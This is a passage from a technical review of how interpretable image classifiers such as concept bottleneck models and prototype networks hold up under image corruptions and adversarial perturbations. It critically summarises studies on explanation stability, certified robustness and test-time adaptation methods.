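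HypCBM was also more accurate than the baseline on 13 of the 15 corruptions, and the paper interprets this as a strong association between stable concepts and robust predictions. Two models are too few to establish that. HypCBM was already more accurate on clean pictures, where its best accuracy was 72.2%, against 67.9% for a label-free CBM on an ordinary CLIP backbone trained on the same 20 million image-text pairs, and 69.5% for one on HypCBM's own backbone. A linear classifier on HypCBM's backbone, the natural black-box comparison, reached 76.3% on clean pictures, but the paper does not report its accuracy on corrupted ones.

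### Prototypes and JPEG compression

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, studied how JPEG compression affects ProtoPNet's similarity scores. They heavily compressed all the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen CUB species and left those of the other 100 unchanged. A similar difference in compression could arise by accident if the pictures of different species came from different sources. They trained three ProtoPNets on these photographs, each with a different backbone.

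They then took compressed test photographs of the compressed species that the network classified correctly. For each one, they recorded the prototype with the highest similarity and measured that prototype's similarity to the uncompressed original. The two versions look almost identical to a person, but the similarity fell sharply. In the three examples they analysed in detail, the prototypes that ranked highest on the compressed photograph generally did not rank highest on the original, so the scores had not all shrunk in proportion.

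The table gives the networks' accuracy in percent.

| Backbone | Same species compressed as in training | No compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

About half of the test photographs are identical in the two columns, so the entire loss comes from the other half, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. The networks had evidently learned to associate compression artefacts with a group of 100 species. The artefacts rule out half of the wrong answers, which probably also explains why accuracy in the first column is higher than the 76% to 80% that Hoffmann and colleagues obtained from ProtoPNets trained on ordinary photographs.

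ProtoPNet's explanation would show the user a bird's head next to a similar head from a training photograph, without indicating that compression contributed to the similarity score. The instability was in a sense correct, because the network relied on the compression artefacts and its scores changed when they disappeared. The explanation is misleading because it presents the score as a resemblance between two heads. A user who saw only the compressed photographs would have found the explanations convincing.

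This experiment demonstrates a learned shortcut, so it is weak evidence of how compression affects an ordinary ProtoPNet. Nauta and Seifert summarise it as showing that ProtoPNet gives perturbed images much lower similarity scores, but in the JPEG experiment the uncompressed originals scored lower.

As a remedy, Hoffmann and colleagues also tried compressing each training photograph, whatever its species, with a probability of 50%. Accuracy was then 75% to 77% with half of the test species compressed and 76% to 78% with none compressed. By the same calculation as before, compression lowered these networks' accuracy by only 2 to 3 points on the affected photographs. The similarities became much less erratic, but some instability remained. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that such countermeasures reduce accuracy, but here only the ResNet-34 network became noticeably less accurate on uncompressed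 photographs, falling from 79.6% to 77.7%.

A second experiment used adversarial perturbations to change the explanation without changing the prediction. The perturbations altered small areas of a photograph, changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, so that a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach instead. The network still identified the species correctly. An automated version of the attack tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes, and it moved at least one of them in 93% of photographs with a ResNet-34 backbone and 99.5% with a ResNet-18. Training against adversarial perturbations reduced these rates to 27% and 34%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points. Ordinary noise is not chosen to move a match, so it should do so less often. Still, the experiment shows that a network can label an image correctly without giving a sensible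 explanation.

### Does a prototype stay on the same body part?

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced a stability score for random noise. It relies on the CUB annotations that mark the positions of 15 body parts, such as the back, breast and eye. For each prototype, they enlarge the similarity map to the size of the photograph and centre a box of 72 × 72 pixels on its peak. They list which body parts fall inside the box, add noise to the photograph, and make the list again. The score is the average share of photographs in which the two lists are identical:

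S = (1/M) · Σⱼ (1/Nⱼ) · Σₓ 1[oⱼ(x) = oⱼ(x + ξ)]

M is the number of prototypes, and Nⱼ is the number of test photographs x of the species that prototype j belongs to. The list oⱼ(x) contains a yes or no for each body part, and ξ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The expression in square brackets is 1 if the lists match and 0 otherwise.

The table shows the stability score in percent for three backbones, and clean accuracy for ResNet-34. A black-box ResNet-34 had an accuracy of 82.3%.

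| Network | Stability, ResNet-34 | Stability, VGG19 | Stability, DenseNet-161 | Accuracy, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 21.6 | 19.8 | 28.9 | 70.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8 | 60.4 | 58.2 | 79.2 |
| ProtoPool | 57.6 | 62.7 | 61.2 | 80.3 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 57.0 | 61.5 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| TesNet | 65.4 | 58.2 | 67.5 | 82.8 |
| Revised ProtoPNet | 66.3 | 56.9 | 61.5 | 82.3 |
| Revised, with score aggregation | 69.9 | 60.5 | 66.6 | 83.6 |
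| Revised, with both modules | 72.1 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 84.0 |

The last three rows are Huang and colleagues' own designs. Their score aggregation module changes the last layer so that each species' score depends only on its own prototypes. In ProtoPNet, the prototypes of one species also affect the scores of the others, so training discourages a chipping sparrow's wing prototype from matching a field sparrow, even though the two wings look almost the same. The module removes this conflict, and it raised stability by 2 to 5 points across five backbones.

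The second module, shallow-deep feature alignment, addresses the assumption that each cell of the feature map describes the patch beneath it. Early layers of a network preserve positions well, while a cell in a deep layer can draw on distant parts of the picture. For both layers, the module computes the similarity t between every pair of cells i and j. It then adds a penalty to the training objective, the average over all pairs of

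max(|t_deep(i, j) − t_shallow(i, j)| − 0.1, 0)

If the early layers represent two places similarly, the deep layer should too. This requirement raised stability by a further 2 to 6 points.

The score is strict in some cases and lenient in others. A prototype fails on a photograph if its box moves by a few pixels and includes the throat as well as the beak, but it passes if the box contains only sky both times, because both lists of body parts are empty. A prototype can also be stable under noise without representing a particular part. Huang and colleagues counted a prototype as consistent if the same body part fell inside its box in at least 80% of its species' photographs, and only 15% to 32% of ProtoPNet's prototypes qualified, depending on the backbone.

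ProtoTree, which uses prototypes as the branching points of a decision tree, has by far the lowest stability scores. But Nauta and Seifert cite earlier work that found it more robust than ProtoPNet. After cropping or rotation, ProtoPNet detected different prototypes, some from other species, while ProtoTree detected the same ones and followed the same path through the tree. The two results are compatible because the earlier work checked which prototypes the network detected, while Huang and colleagues checked where on the bird each prototype matched. A ProtoTree could follow the same path even if a prototype's best match moved from the wing to the tail, and a user looking at the highlighted patches would then see a different explanation.

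Huang and colleagues report that more accurate networks generally have higher stability scores. One exception is TesNet on VGG19, which was 3.4 points more accurate than ProtoPNet but 2.2 points less stable. The accuracies are for clean photographs, so the correlation does not show that networks with stable prototypes keep their accuracy in noise. The stability score covers all test photographs of a species, including any that the network misclassifies after noise is added. Noise disturbs fine detail all over the picture, so the ranking might be different for blur or fog.

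### Three prototype networks under a mild mixture of corruptions

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on images with several changes applied at once. They raised brightness, contrast and saturation by 12.5%, shifted the hue slightly, and added 5% noise, light JPEG compression and a small blur. A person would recognise the object about as easily as before, so there is little reason for the explanation to change. All three networks used a ResNet-50 backbone with a 7 × 7 grid and trained on images with altered colours and geometry. The researchers trained each network four times on each of four datasets: birds, cars, animals against varying backgrounds, and animals with several attributes to predict at once.

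They measured continuity in seven ways, and lower is better for all of them. The measures that involve prototypes use only the five prototypes that best match each picture.

| What changes | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Position of the best match | Number of grid steps between the old and new peak |
| Strength of the best match | Change in the highest similarity, divided by its original value |
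| Area of the match | 1 minus the Jaccard overlap of the cells above half of the map's range |
| Strength across the whole map | 1 minus the sum of the smaller values divided by the sum of the larger values, cell by cell |
| Rank of the prototype | Change in its position among all prototypes, ordered by similarity |
| Class scores | Same formula as for the whole map, applied to the scores of all classes |
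| Rank of the predicted class | Change in its position among all classes |

Suppose a gull's head matches a prototype with a similarity of 4 in the second row and third column of the grid. After the corruption, the prototype's best match is in the third row and fifth column, with a similarity of 3. The match has moved three steps (one row and two columns), and its strength has fallen by 25%. If the prototype was the strongest on the clean picture and is now the fourth strongest, its rank has fallen by three.

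PIP-Net was the most stable in both the position and the strength of its matches. Schlinge and colleagues expected this, because it is trained to give two altered copies of a picture the same prototypes. The rank of its prototypes varied more than their strength did. They attribute this to the leading prototypes having such similar scores that a small change can reorder them. Someone reading the explanation might therefore see the same parts in a different order. In some cases, PIP-Net's class scores changed more than those of the other two networks, but the predicted class usually kept its rank.

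The test alters colours, as PIP-Net's training did, so PIP-Net's lead may be smaller under a corruption that none of the networks was trained on. PIP-Net's scores also have a maximum of 1, and a score near the maximum can stay almost the same when the features change somewhat. This stability is an advantage if the last layer uses the same scores, but the difference in scale makes a comparison with ProtoPNet's similarities less direct.

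In the other two networks, explanations could become more stable without predictions doing the same. Removing prototypes that appeared to represent the background made ProtoPNet's ranking of prototypes slightly more stable on birds and cars, but the class scores and the rank of the predicted class were no more stable than before. In ProtoPool, too, a more stable ranking of prototypes did not always lead to a more stable predicted class. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that these networks combine their prototypes in complicated ways. On average, more than 1,300 of ProtoPNet's prototypes had a non-negligible similarity to each bird photograph, compared with about 68 of PIP-Net's. Seeing five stable prototypes gives a user little assurance that the prediction is stable if hundreds of others contribute to it.

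ProtoPNet was also more sensitive to the corruptions on the animal pictures with varying backgrounds than on birds or cars. Telling a dog from a horse is easier than telling two sparrows apart, and Schlinge and colleagues suspect that on easier tasks the network relies on simple features such as colour. ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, was more stable than ProtoPNet on both animal datasets. The position of its best match moved more than the overall area did, so a display that marks only that position would exaggerate how much the explanation had changed.

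PIP-Net's stability also does not guarantee accuracy on harder images. It did worst of Pham and colleagues' interpretable models on the real photographs in OOD-CV, although their networks were trained on different data.

### Heat maps of ordinary networks

A black-box network's heat maps also change under corruption. Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, study class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. The map for class c is

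M_c = Σₖ w_(k,c) · fₖ

where fₖ is the k-th feature map of the last convolutional layer and w_(k,c) is the weight that connects it to class c. On clean pictures, the maps of the networks they tested concentrated on the object. On corrupted pictures they moved elsewhere or broke into pieces. Zhang and colleagues write that these shifts strongly correlate with the loss of accuracy. They illustrate the shifts with eight examples but give neither an average displacement nor a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to judge how common or how large the shifts are.

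Their method, also called AR2, trains a network to restore the maps. It computes a frozen copy of the original network's maps for each clean picture, then adjusts the backbone of a second copy so that its maps for both the clean and corrupted versions match them. The matching covers only the classes that rank highest on either version. This step alternates with ordinary training on clean and corrupted pictures, which restores any accuracy lost in the matching.

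The table gives the mean corruption error in percent. The networks are ResNet-34 for the two CIFAR sets and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.2 | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| Ordinary training step alone | 82.0 | 69.2 | not reported |
| AugMix | 42.5 | 61.4 | 64.1 |
| AR2 | 30.4 | 48.7 | 54.0 |

The comparison with AugMix is uneven. AR2 trains a separate network for each corruption, using images with that corruption at severity 3, and each network is scored only on the corruption it was trained on. AugMix uses one network for all corruptions and does not train on the test corruptions. A user of AR2 would have to know in advance which corruption to expect. But some of the benefit transfers to other corruptions. On ImageNet-C, Zhang and colleagues tested each of the fifteen networks on the other fourteen corruptions, and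 in 138 of the 210 cases the network did at least as well as the original. In the remaining cases, the corruption error rose by less than one point on average.

The second row of the table is the better control, because it leaves out only the realignment of the maps. The gap of 20 to 50 points suggests that realignment contributes a great deal. But the control is weak. Even after training on images with Gaussian noise, its corruption error for that noise on CIFAR-10-C was 166%, only a little below the original network's 186%. Training on a corruption usually helps much more, so the control may not have trained for long enough.

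It is also unclear whether AR2's benefit comes from the position of the heat map. A ResNet averages each feature map over the whole picture and then computes a weighted sum, so the average of M_c over all positions equals the score for class c, apart from a constant. If AR2 made every class's map identical on the clean and corrupted pictures, the class scores and the prediction would be identical too. Part of AR2's benefit could therefore come from matching the scores, regardless of which parts of the picture the network uses. To separate the two effects, one could train a network to match only the average of each map and compare its accuracy with AR2's.

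AR2 also assumes that the map for the clean picture is worth preserving. If a network recognises a tench by the angler's fingers, as BagNet often did, AR2 will train it to keep relying on them in fog. If fog hides a gull's beak completely, the training still pushes the map towards where the beak would be. The maps would be more stable, but a user might wrongly conclude that the network had detected the beak.

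### Built-in and post-hoc explanations on the same pictures

None of these studies compares an explanation built into a classifier with a post-hoc one on the same corrupted photographs. Pham and colleagues came closest by comparing CAVE's built-in concepts with concepts extracted post hoc from NOVUM, but their measure does not pair a corrupted picture with its clean original. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* compares two CBMs, Huang and colleagues and Schlinge and colleagues compare part-prototype networks, and Zhang and colleagues study only ordinary networks. The studies' results cannot be combined, because a Jaccard overlap of 0.7 between concept lists and a stability score of 70% for body parts measure different things.

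In post-hoc CBMs, the concept scores depend only on the frozen backbone and the list of concepts. If a black-box linear classifier on the same backbone displayed these scores next to its answer, they would change by exactly the same amount in fog, even though its label would not depend on them. The same is true of HypCBM, whose activations come from a frozen backbone without further training, so its stability comes from the backbone and the activation rule. Using the concepts to compute the label makes the explanation more correct, because the user sees the numbers that led to the answer, but it does not make the concept list more stable.

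The question remains open for designs that retrain the backbone, such as ProtoPNet. Huang and colleagues' procedure could be adapted to test it by training a ProtoPNet and a black-box classifier from the same starting weights, then centring the same 72-pixel box on the peak of the ProtoPNet's strongest prototype map and on the peak of the black-box network's class activation map. Repeating this with each corruption would show which box more often stays on the same body part. Comparing only photographs that both classifiers still identify correctly would prevent a difference in accuracy from being mistaken for a difference in stability.

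## Why do studies of interpretable models and robustness disagree?

Some published studies describe concept bottleneck models as more robust than black-box classifiers, while others describe them as fragile. They disagree mostly because the researchers changed different things and counted different outcomes as failures. The best-known studies on both sides used adversarial perturbations, so their results don't transfer easily to fog or blur.

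### Attacks on the concepts and attacks on the label

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an attacker could change the concepts that a concept bottleneck model predicts without changing its predicted label. The attack searches for a perturbation that changes the predicted concepts as much as possible while keeping the label the same and changing no pixel by more than a small limit. An erasure attack removes a detected concept, such as "hooked beak". An introduction attack adds concepts that the model had not detected, and a confounding attack does both.

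They attacked 500 test images from each of three datasets, skipping any that the model already misclassified. The table gives the percentage of targeted concepts that the erasure attack removed. The X-ray concepts are graded, so one counts as erased if it changes by more than a set threshold.

| Model | Handwritten digits | CUB birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Sequential CBM | 44 | 56 | 54 |
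| Joint CBM trained on attacked images | 22 | 32 | 5 |

After the confounding attack, the joint CBM's lists of bird concepts had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.20, or about 7 shared concepts out of 20. An ordinary adversarial attack, which ignores the concept scores, erased just 1% of the targeted bird concepts. The 1% figure probably understates how much the ordinary attack disturbed the concepts, since the overlap under that attack was 0.51.

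The concept predictions of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) are clearly fragile, but this doesn't show that the model is less robust than a black-box classifier. The main experiments include no black-box classifier, and the attack keeps the label fixed by design, so it can't lower label accuracy. A fair comparison would train simple linear classifiers to predict the same concepts from a black-box network's features, then attack those predictions too.

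Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, measured label accuracy instead. They used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the model's error, without changing any pixel by more than ε in total. On CUB, the standard network was more accurate than the CBMs on clean photographs and at values of ε up to 0.001. Above that, the sequential CBM was the most accurate. At 0.005, it was 10.7 points ahead of the standard network and 9.0 ahead of the joint CBM.

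The lead disappeared once all the networks had trained on attacked images. The standard network was then about 9 points more accurate than the CBMs under attack on CUB. It also did better against two other attacks, which Rasheed and colleagues ran only on networks trained this way. Their conclusion that CBMs are inherently more robust therefore rests on networks without such training and, for birds, on the stronger attacks. Even in those tests, the attack may have worked less well on the CBM because the gradient it follows was tiny. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the error changes with the pixels, and concept scores very close to 0 or 1 can shrink it. If that happened, a different attack might succeed.

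Rasheed and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They define a model's vulnerability as

V = ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖

which is the length of the gradient of the output f with respect to the image x. For a CBM, f(x) = h(g(x)), so the gradient is the product of the gradients of the concept predictor g and the label predictor h. They argue that this product must be smaller than a standard network's gradient because g discards irrelevant variation. But they write the standard network as h(g(x)) as well, and give it the same two parts with the same sizes. The chain rule applies equally to both, so the argument assumes the filtering that it is supposed to prove. The matching architecture is a strength of the experiment, however. Any difference should come from training on concepts, since the standard network has an equally narrow layer.

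The two studies do agree that sequential training usually gives a more robust CBM than joint training. Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training encourages accidental correlations between concepts and labels, which an attacker can exploit. In their X-ray results, however, the confounding attack changed the sequential model's concept values more than the joint model's, by an average of 1.06 compared with 0.57.

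Otherwise, the results are compatible. A CBM could keep the right label on more attacked photographs than a standard network does, even if an attacker could still change its concepts without changing the label. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes changes to the image, aimed at either the label or the concepts, from changes made directly to the concept scores. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculates changes to the scores for 15 CUB species and reports that small ones can switch the label. Like other tests that alter the scores directly, this leaves out the backbone.

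### One image generator, two kinds of change

*Interpretable but Fragile?* attributes the conflict to such differences and compares both types of classifier in a common test. The test images come from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The generator also has an internal layer of concepts, 15 of them for birds, so an image can be changed through either its latent code or its concepts.

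- A geometric change adds a little noise to the latent code, which alters the picture in a continuous way.
- A semantic change swaps some concepts between "present" and "absent" before the generator finishes the picture.

The test compares a ResNet-50 with a post-hoc CBM on the same backbone, using only generated pictures on which the two initially agree. The prediction flip rate is the percentage of these pictures whose predicted label then changes. The table gives the results for birds.

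| Change | ResNet-50 | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, strength 0.05 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Latent noise, strength 0.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| Latent noise, strength 0.8 | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| 1 concept swapped | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| 5 concepts swapped | 77.7 | 80.1 |
| 10 concepts swapped | 90.0 | 90.4 |

The CBM had the higher flip rate at all nine strengths tested. After correction for nine comparisons, only the difference at five swapped concepts was statistically significant (p = 0.032). The other eight had corrected p-values between 0.07 and 0.10, but because all nine differences were in the same direction, a small disadvantage for this CBM seems likely. The repeated measurements used different samples of pictures with the same two trained networks, so they don't show whether the disadvantage would persist after retraining.

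A flipped prediction can also be correct. If the generator removes a bird's red breast, the new picture may look like a different species, so a good classifier should change its answer. Latent noise can have the same effect, and at strength 0.8 it changed about 4 of the 15 concepts on average. The flip rate therefore measures sensitivity to changes in the picture's content, and some of these changes should alter the label, unlike image corruptions, which never should.

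The number of changed concepts poorly predicted how often the label flipped. Latent noise at strength 0.3 changed about two concepts per picture, yet the CBM's flip rate was 76.6%, close to the 80.1% for five swapped concepts. The distance that the CBM's concept scores moved predicted flips better, at 3.26 for the latent noise and 3.61 for the five swaps. Someone testing a CBM in fog could record the same distance to detect changes in the scores that don't show up in a count of changed concepts.

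The same test on RIVAL-10 doesn't show which of the two designs is more robust, because the task is too easy. The dataset has ten easily distinguished categories of everyday pictures and 18 concepts. Latent noise changed at most 0.02% of either classifier's predictions. Even swapping ten concepts flipped only 6.2% of the ResNet-50's predictions and 6.1% of the CBM's.

### Guarantees and attacks

Random changes might miss the few that would fool a classifier. The team therefore also used randomised smoothing, which gives a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to the latent code many times, here 1,000, and takes a vote among the resulting predictions. If the winning class has a large enough majority, no latent change shorter than a certain length can alter the result of the vote. For noise with standard deviation σ, this length, called the certified radius, is

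R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two classes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.10 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.13. With shares of 60% and 40%, it is only about 0.03. In practice, the method uses cautious estimates of the shares, and it abstains if the vote is too close. The guarantee applies to the vote and not to a single prediction.

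On the bird pictures with σ = 0.10, the vote kept the original label for 81.7% of pictures with the ResNet-50 and 77.2% with the CBM. The average certified radius was 0.103 for the ResNet-50 and 0.092 for the CBM. The ResNet-50 also did better at σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.30. At the lowest noise level, the CBM kept slightly more labels, but its average radius was still smaller.

A similar method guarantees that the vote won't change if someone swaps up to a given number of concepts. For birds, the average guaranteed number was below 0.01 for both classifiers, so hardly any picture was certified against even one swap. With averages this low, the differences between the classifiers are meaningless.

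The team then attacked both classifiers through the generator by searching for the latent code or concept values that would cause an error. The table gives the percentage of bird pictures that kept their original label.

| What the attacker changes | Limit | ResNet-50 | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5 | 37.5 |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0 | 23.5 |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72.0 | 60.5 |
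| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44.0 | 41.0 |

The CBM was more robust to latent attacks and less robust to concept attacks. If this test used 200 pictures, as the paper's other tests did, the three-point gap in the last row could easily be chance, but the other gaps are harder to explain that way. The attack limits are evidently on a different scale from the certified radii. Nearly all pictures had a certified radius above 0.01 in the smoothing test, yet attacks with a limit of 0.01 still changed most predictions, even after smoothing.

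*Interpretable but Fragile?* concludes that a concept bottleneck weakens geometric attacks but also creates a new vulnerability. The second claim needs qualifying, because the attacker changed the generator's concepts, not the CBM's, and both classifiers received only the finished picture. A more likely reason for the CBM's weakness is that its decision depends on a few directions in feature space, and changing the generator's concepts shifts the picture's features along some of them.

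The ranking of the classifiers also depended on whether the latent changes were random or deliberate. The CBM changed its answer more often than the other classifier under random noise, but less often under attack. Both tests used the same two networks, so even a fair comparison under attack can give the wrong ranking for non-adversarial changes.

### Similar classes, longer concept lists and prototypes

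To find out why the results for birds and everyday pictures differ, the team made RIVAL-10 harder by adding ten categories that were either similar or dissimilar to the original ten. With the dissimilar categories, the ResNet-50 and the CBM both still had flip rates below 1% under moderate latent noise. With the similar ones, the rates rose to 8.0% for the ResNet-50 and 6.1% for the CBM. The team therefore suggests that concept bottlenecks are particularly useful when categories resemble each other.

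Its own results with another backbone contradict this. With DenseNet-161 on the same 20 categories, the black-box network had a flip rate of 6.7% under moderate latent noise and the CBM had 10.0%. With ten concepts swapped, the gap was wider, with rates of 14.1% for the black-box network and 22.2% for the CBM. The black-box network also did slightly better on the bird test, which has 200 categories that are often very similar. Similar categories clearly make both designs less stable, but which design is more stable seems to depend on the backbone.

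The effect of a longer concept list is equally uncertain. The team extended RIVAL-10's list from 18 concepts to 27 and then 36, using a language model to suggest the new ones. The table shows the flip rates when ten concepts change.

| Concepts in the list | ResNet-50 | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79 | 5.74 |
| 27 | 9.42 | 9.29 |
| 36 | 2.65 | 3.11 |

With 27 concepts, the CBM did better by 0.13 points, but each rate varied by about 0.9 between samples of pictures. *Interpretable but Fragile?* nonetheless interprets this gap as a slight advantage for the CBM, perhaps because some of the extra concepts were redundant. With 36 concepts, the CBM did worse by 0.46 points, which is larger than the variation of about 0.2.

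ResNet-50 uses no concepts, yet its flip rate rose from 5.8% to 9.4% and then fell to 2.7% as the list of concepts grew. The longer lists must have changed the test itself, for example because swapping ten concepts out of 36 alters a picture less than swapping ten out of 18. Models can therefore be compared fairly only within a row of the table, and comparing rows doesn't show whether a CBM becomes more robust with more concepts.

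In the same study, PixPNet, a part-prototype network that ties its decisions to specific parts of the picture, was less stable than the ResNet-50 on generated birds in all four settings tried. Its flip rate was 28.7% under the weaker latent noise, against 24.0% for the ResNet-50, and 57.4% against 54.3% when each concept had a 20% chance of being swapped. The two networks have different architectures, so the prototypes may not be responsible for the gap. With smoothing at σ = 0.05, the vote kept the label for 88.9% of pictures with PixPNet and 88.4% with the ResNet-50, but PixPNet's average certified radius was about a quarter smaller.

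The paper acknowledges that results may differ on real photographs, which a generator may not be able to reproduce. It covers only CBMs built on frozen backbones, so it can't explain why Sinha et al. and Rasheed et al. found differences between joint and sequential training. Its broader claim that the ranking depends on the test is well supported, but its advice on when to use a concept bottleneck is not.

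### What do attacks reveal about fog and blur?

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), from the group that later proposed the overlapping score, tests whether networks that resist adversarial perturbations also handle ordinary disturbances such as noise, blur, low contrast, occlusion and rotation. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet pictures into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, making some robust to adversarial perturbations and others to ordinary disturbances. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent, and reached the same conclusion with a ResNet-50. They did not test fog, and they dropped JPEG compression because the standard network kept more than 97% of its accuracy under it. Because the study used small classification tasks and older networks, it is better taken as a reason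 not to infer one kind of robustness from the other than as proof that they are always independent.

A rough calculation shows why the two can come apart. Suppose a classifier scores "herring gull" 2 points higher than "common gull". For a small change δ to the image, the lead changes by about

‖∇‖ · ‖δ‖ · cos θ

where ‖∇‖ is the length of the lead's gradient, ‖δ‖ the length of the change, and θ the angle between them. An attacker chooses δ to point directly against the gradient, so only the gradient's length matters. If classifier A has a gradient of length 10 and classifier B one of length 4, the attacker needs a change of length 0.2 to fool A and 0.5 to fool B. B is more robust to attack.

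Fog changes an image in a particular pattern, and it does little harm if the classifier is insensitive to that pattern. Suppose a light mist makes a change of length 5, whose cosine with the gradient is −0.02 for A and −0.2 for B. A's lead falls by 1 point, and A still classifies the gull correctly. B's lead falls by 4 points, even though its gradient is shorter, and B misclassifies the gull. The formula is only approximate for a change this large, but the example shows that a short gradient, which is what Rasheed and colleagues mean by low vulnerability, doesn't guarantee robustness to fog.

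Random noise is a partial exception. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel changes the lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of about σ‖∇‖, so a smaller gradient helps against weak noise as well as attacks. Results from attacks should therefore carry over better to noise than to fog, at least when the noise is weak.

The published results for CBMs show little sign of this. A sequential CBM did better than the standard network under Rasheed and colleagues' strong attack, but one with the same type of backbone did slightly worse than the standard network on Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's corrupted bird photographs. Even on the photographs with added noise, the independent CBM did worse than the standard network. The two studies used different numbers of concepts and trained their networks separately, so this is not a controlled comparison. It would be easy to do one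 by running both the attack and the corruptions on the same trained networks.

Sinha and colleagues' results are more relevant to explanation stability than to accuracy. But their attacker searches for the most damaging change that is too small to notice, so a 66% erasure rate is almost no evidence of how often mist would remove "hooked beak" from the list. The same caution applies to the work of several groups who have shown how to manipulate part-prototype networks so that their explanations mislead users.

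Proofs of robustness can cover every change to an input up to a given size, whether or not someone chose the change deliberately. In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2025) prove such guarantees for a prototype-based classifier. They extend Classification-by-Components, an earlier probabilistic design that could produce contradictory explanations, and derive a training objective that directly optimises robustness. They claim provable guarantees for the shallow version of their design and state-of-the-art accuracy on several benchmarks for the deep version.

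Robustness is easier to prove for a prototype classifier that doesn't use a deep network. The simplest kind gives an image the class of its nearest prototype. Suppose an image lies at distance 3 from the nearest prototype of its own class and 5 from the nearest prototype of any other. If the image moves by a distance r, its distance to each prototype changes by at most r, so the label cannot change if r is less than 1. In a deep prototype network, the same reasoning applies to distances between features. A guarantee about the image also requires a limit on how far a given change in the pixels can move the features, and for deep networks the provable limits are usually very loose.

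Even a good guarantee of this type may not cover fog. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If each lies between 0 and 1 and an attacker changes every one by 1/255, the total change has a length of about 1.5. A fog that changes every number by 0.2 has a length of about 78. A guarantee large enough to cover that fog would also have to cover every other change of the same length, including many that turn a picture of a herring gull into one of a different bird. For heavy corruptions, a useful proof would need to address the specific corruption, for instance by covering every thickness of fog in a particular fog model.

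## What makes an interpretable classifier hold up better?

Human correction has the largest measured effect of the remedies that use the readable step. On noisy bird photographs, setting two fifths of a CBM's concept groups by hand raised its accuracy from 14% to 78%. Automatic adaptation to corrupted pictures raised accuracy by only two or three points for CBMs with named concepts, and lowered it when the corruption was severe. Training on altered pictures helps many classifiers, but there is little evidence that it helps interpretable ones more than others.

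### Three ways a concept bottleneck can fail

*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes how a concept bottleneck model (CBM) with a frozen backbone can fail after deployment.

- The concept scores change although the concepts have not. For example, blur lowers the score for "grey wing" on a bird whose wing is still visibly grey.
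- The concepts change and the last layer cannot cope. A classifier that learned to treat "water" as evidence for a waterbird will misclassify a duck on a lawn, even if it correctly detects that there is no water.
- The concept list is incomplete. If it describes only backgrounds, no choice of weights will identify birds reliably in new places.

Noise, blur and fog mainly cause the first failure. Choi and colleagues assume that these corruptions should not change the distribution of concept scores. This assumption is reasonable for a slight blur, but not for fog thick enough to hide a bird's beak.

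### Adapting the bottleneck without labels

The CONDA method adjusts each part of the CBM using batches of unlabelled test pictures. It first gives each picture a guessed label, called a pseudo-label, using two black-box classifiers on the same backbone. One is a linear classifier trained on clean pictures, and the other is a zero-shot classifier, which compares each picture with the written names of the categories. The pseudo-label is the prediction of whichever classifier is more confident.

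CONDA then adjusts the concept vectors, the directions in feature space that produce the concept scores. For each category, it has stored the mean and covariance of the scores on the training pictures. It changes the matrix of concept vectors C to minimise the batch average of

log(D_own / D_other) + λ·‖C − C₀‖²

where D_own is the squared distance between a picture's concept scores and the mean for its pseudo-labelled category, measured relative to that category's usual spread. D_other is the average distance to the other categories. The last term penalises moving far from the original vectors C₀.

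Suppose "grey wing" is the only concept, and its score is typically 0.8 for herring gulls and 0.4 for a darker species, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both. Fog lowers a herring gull's score to 0.5, so D_own is 9, D_other is 1 and the logarithm of their ratio is 2.2. If a new concept vector raises the score to 0.75, the distances become 0.25 and 12.25 and the logarithm falls to −3.9.

In the second step, CONDA refits the last layer to the pseudo-labels, with a penalty that keeps most weights small or zero. Finally, it adds a few new concept vectors, usually five. It trains them to improve agreement with the pseudo-labels without duplicating existing concepts. The adjusted values carry over to the next batch, so a bad adjustment can persist.

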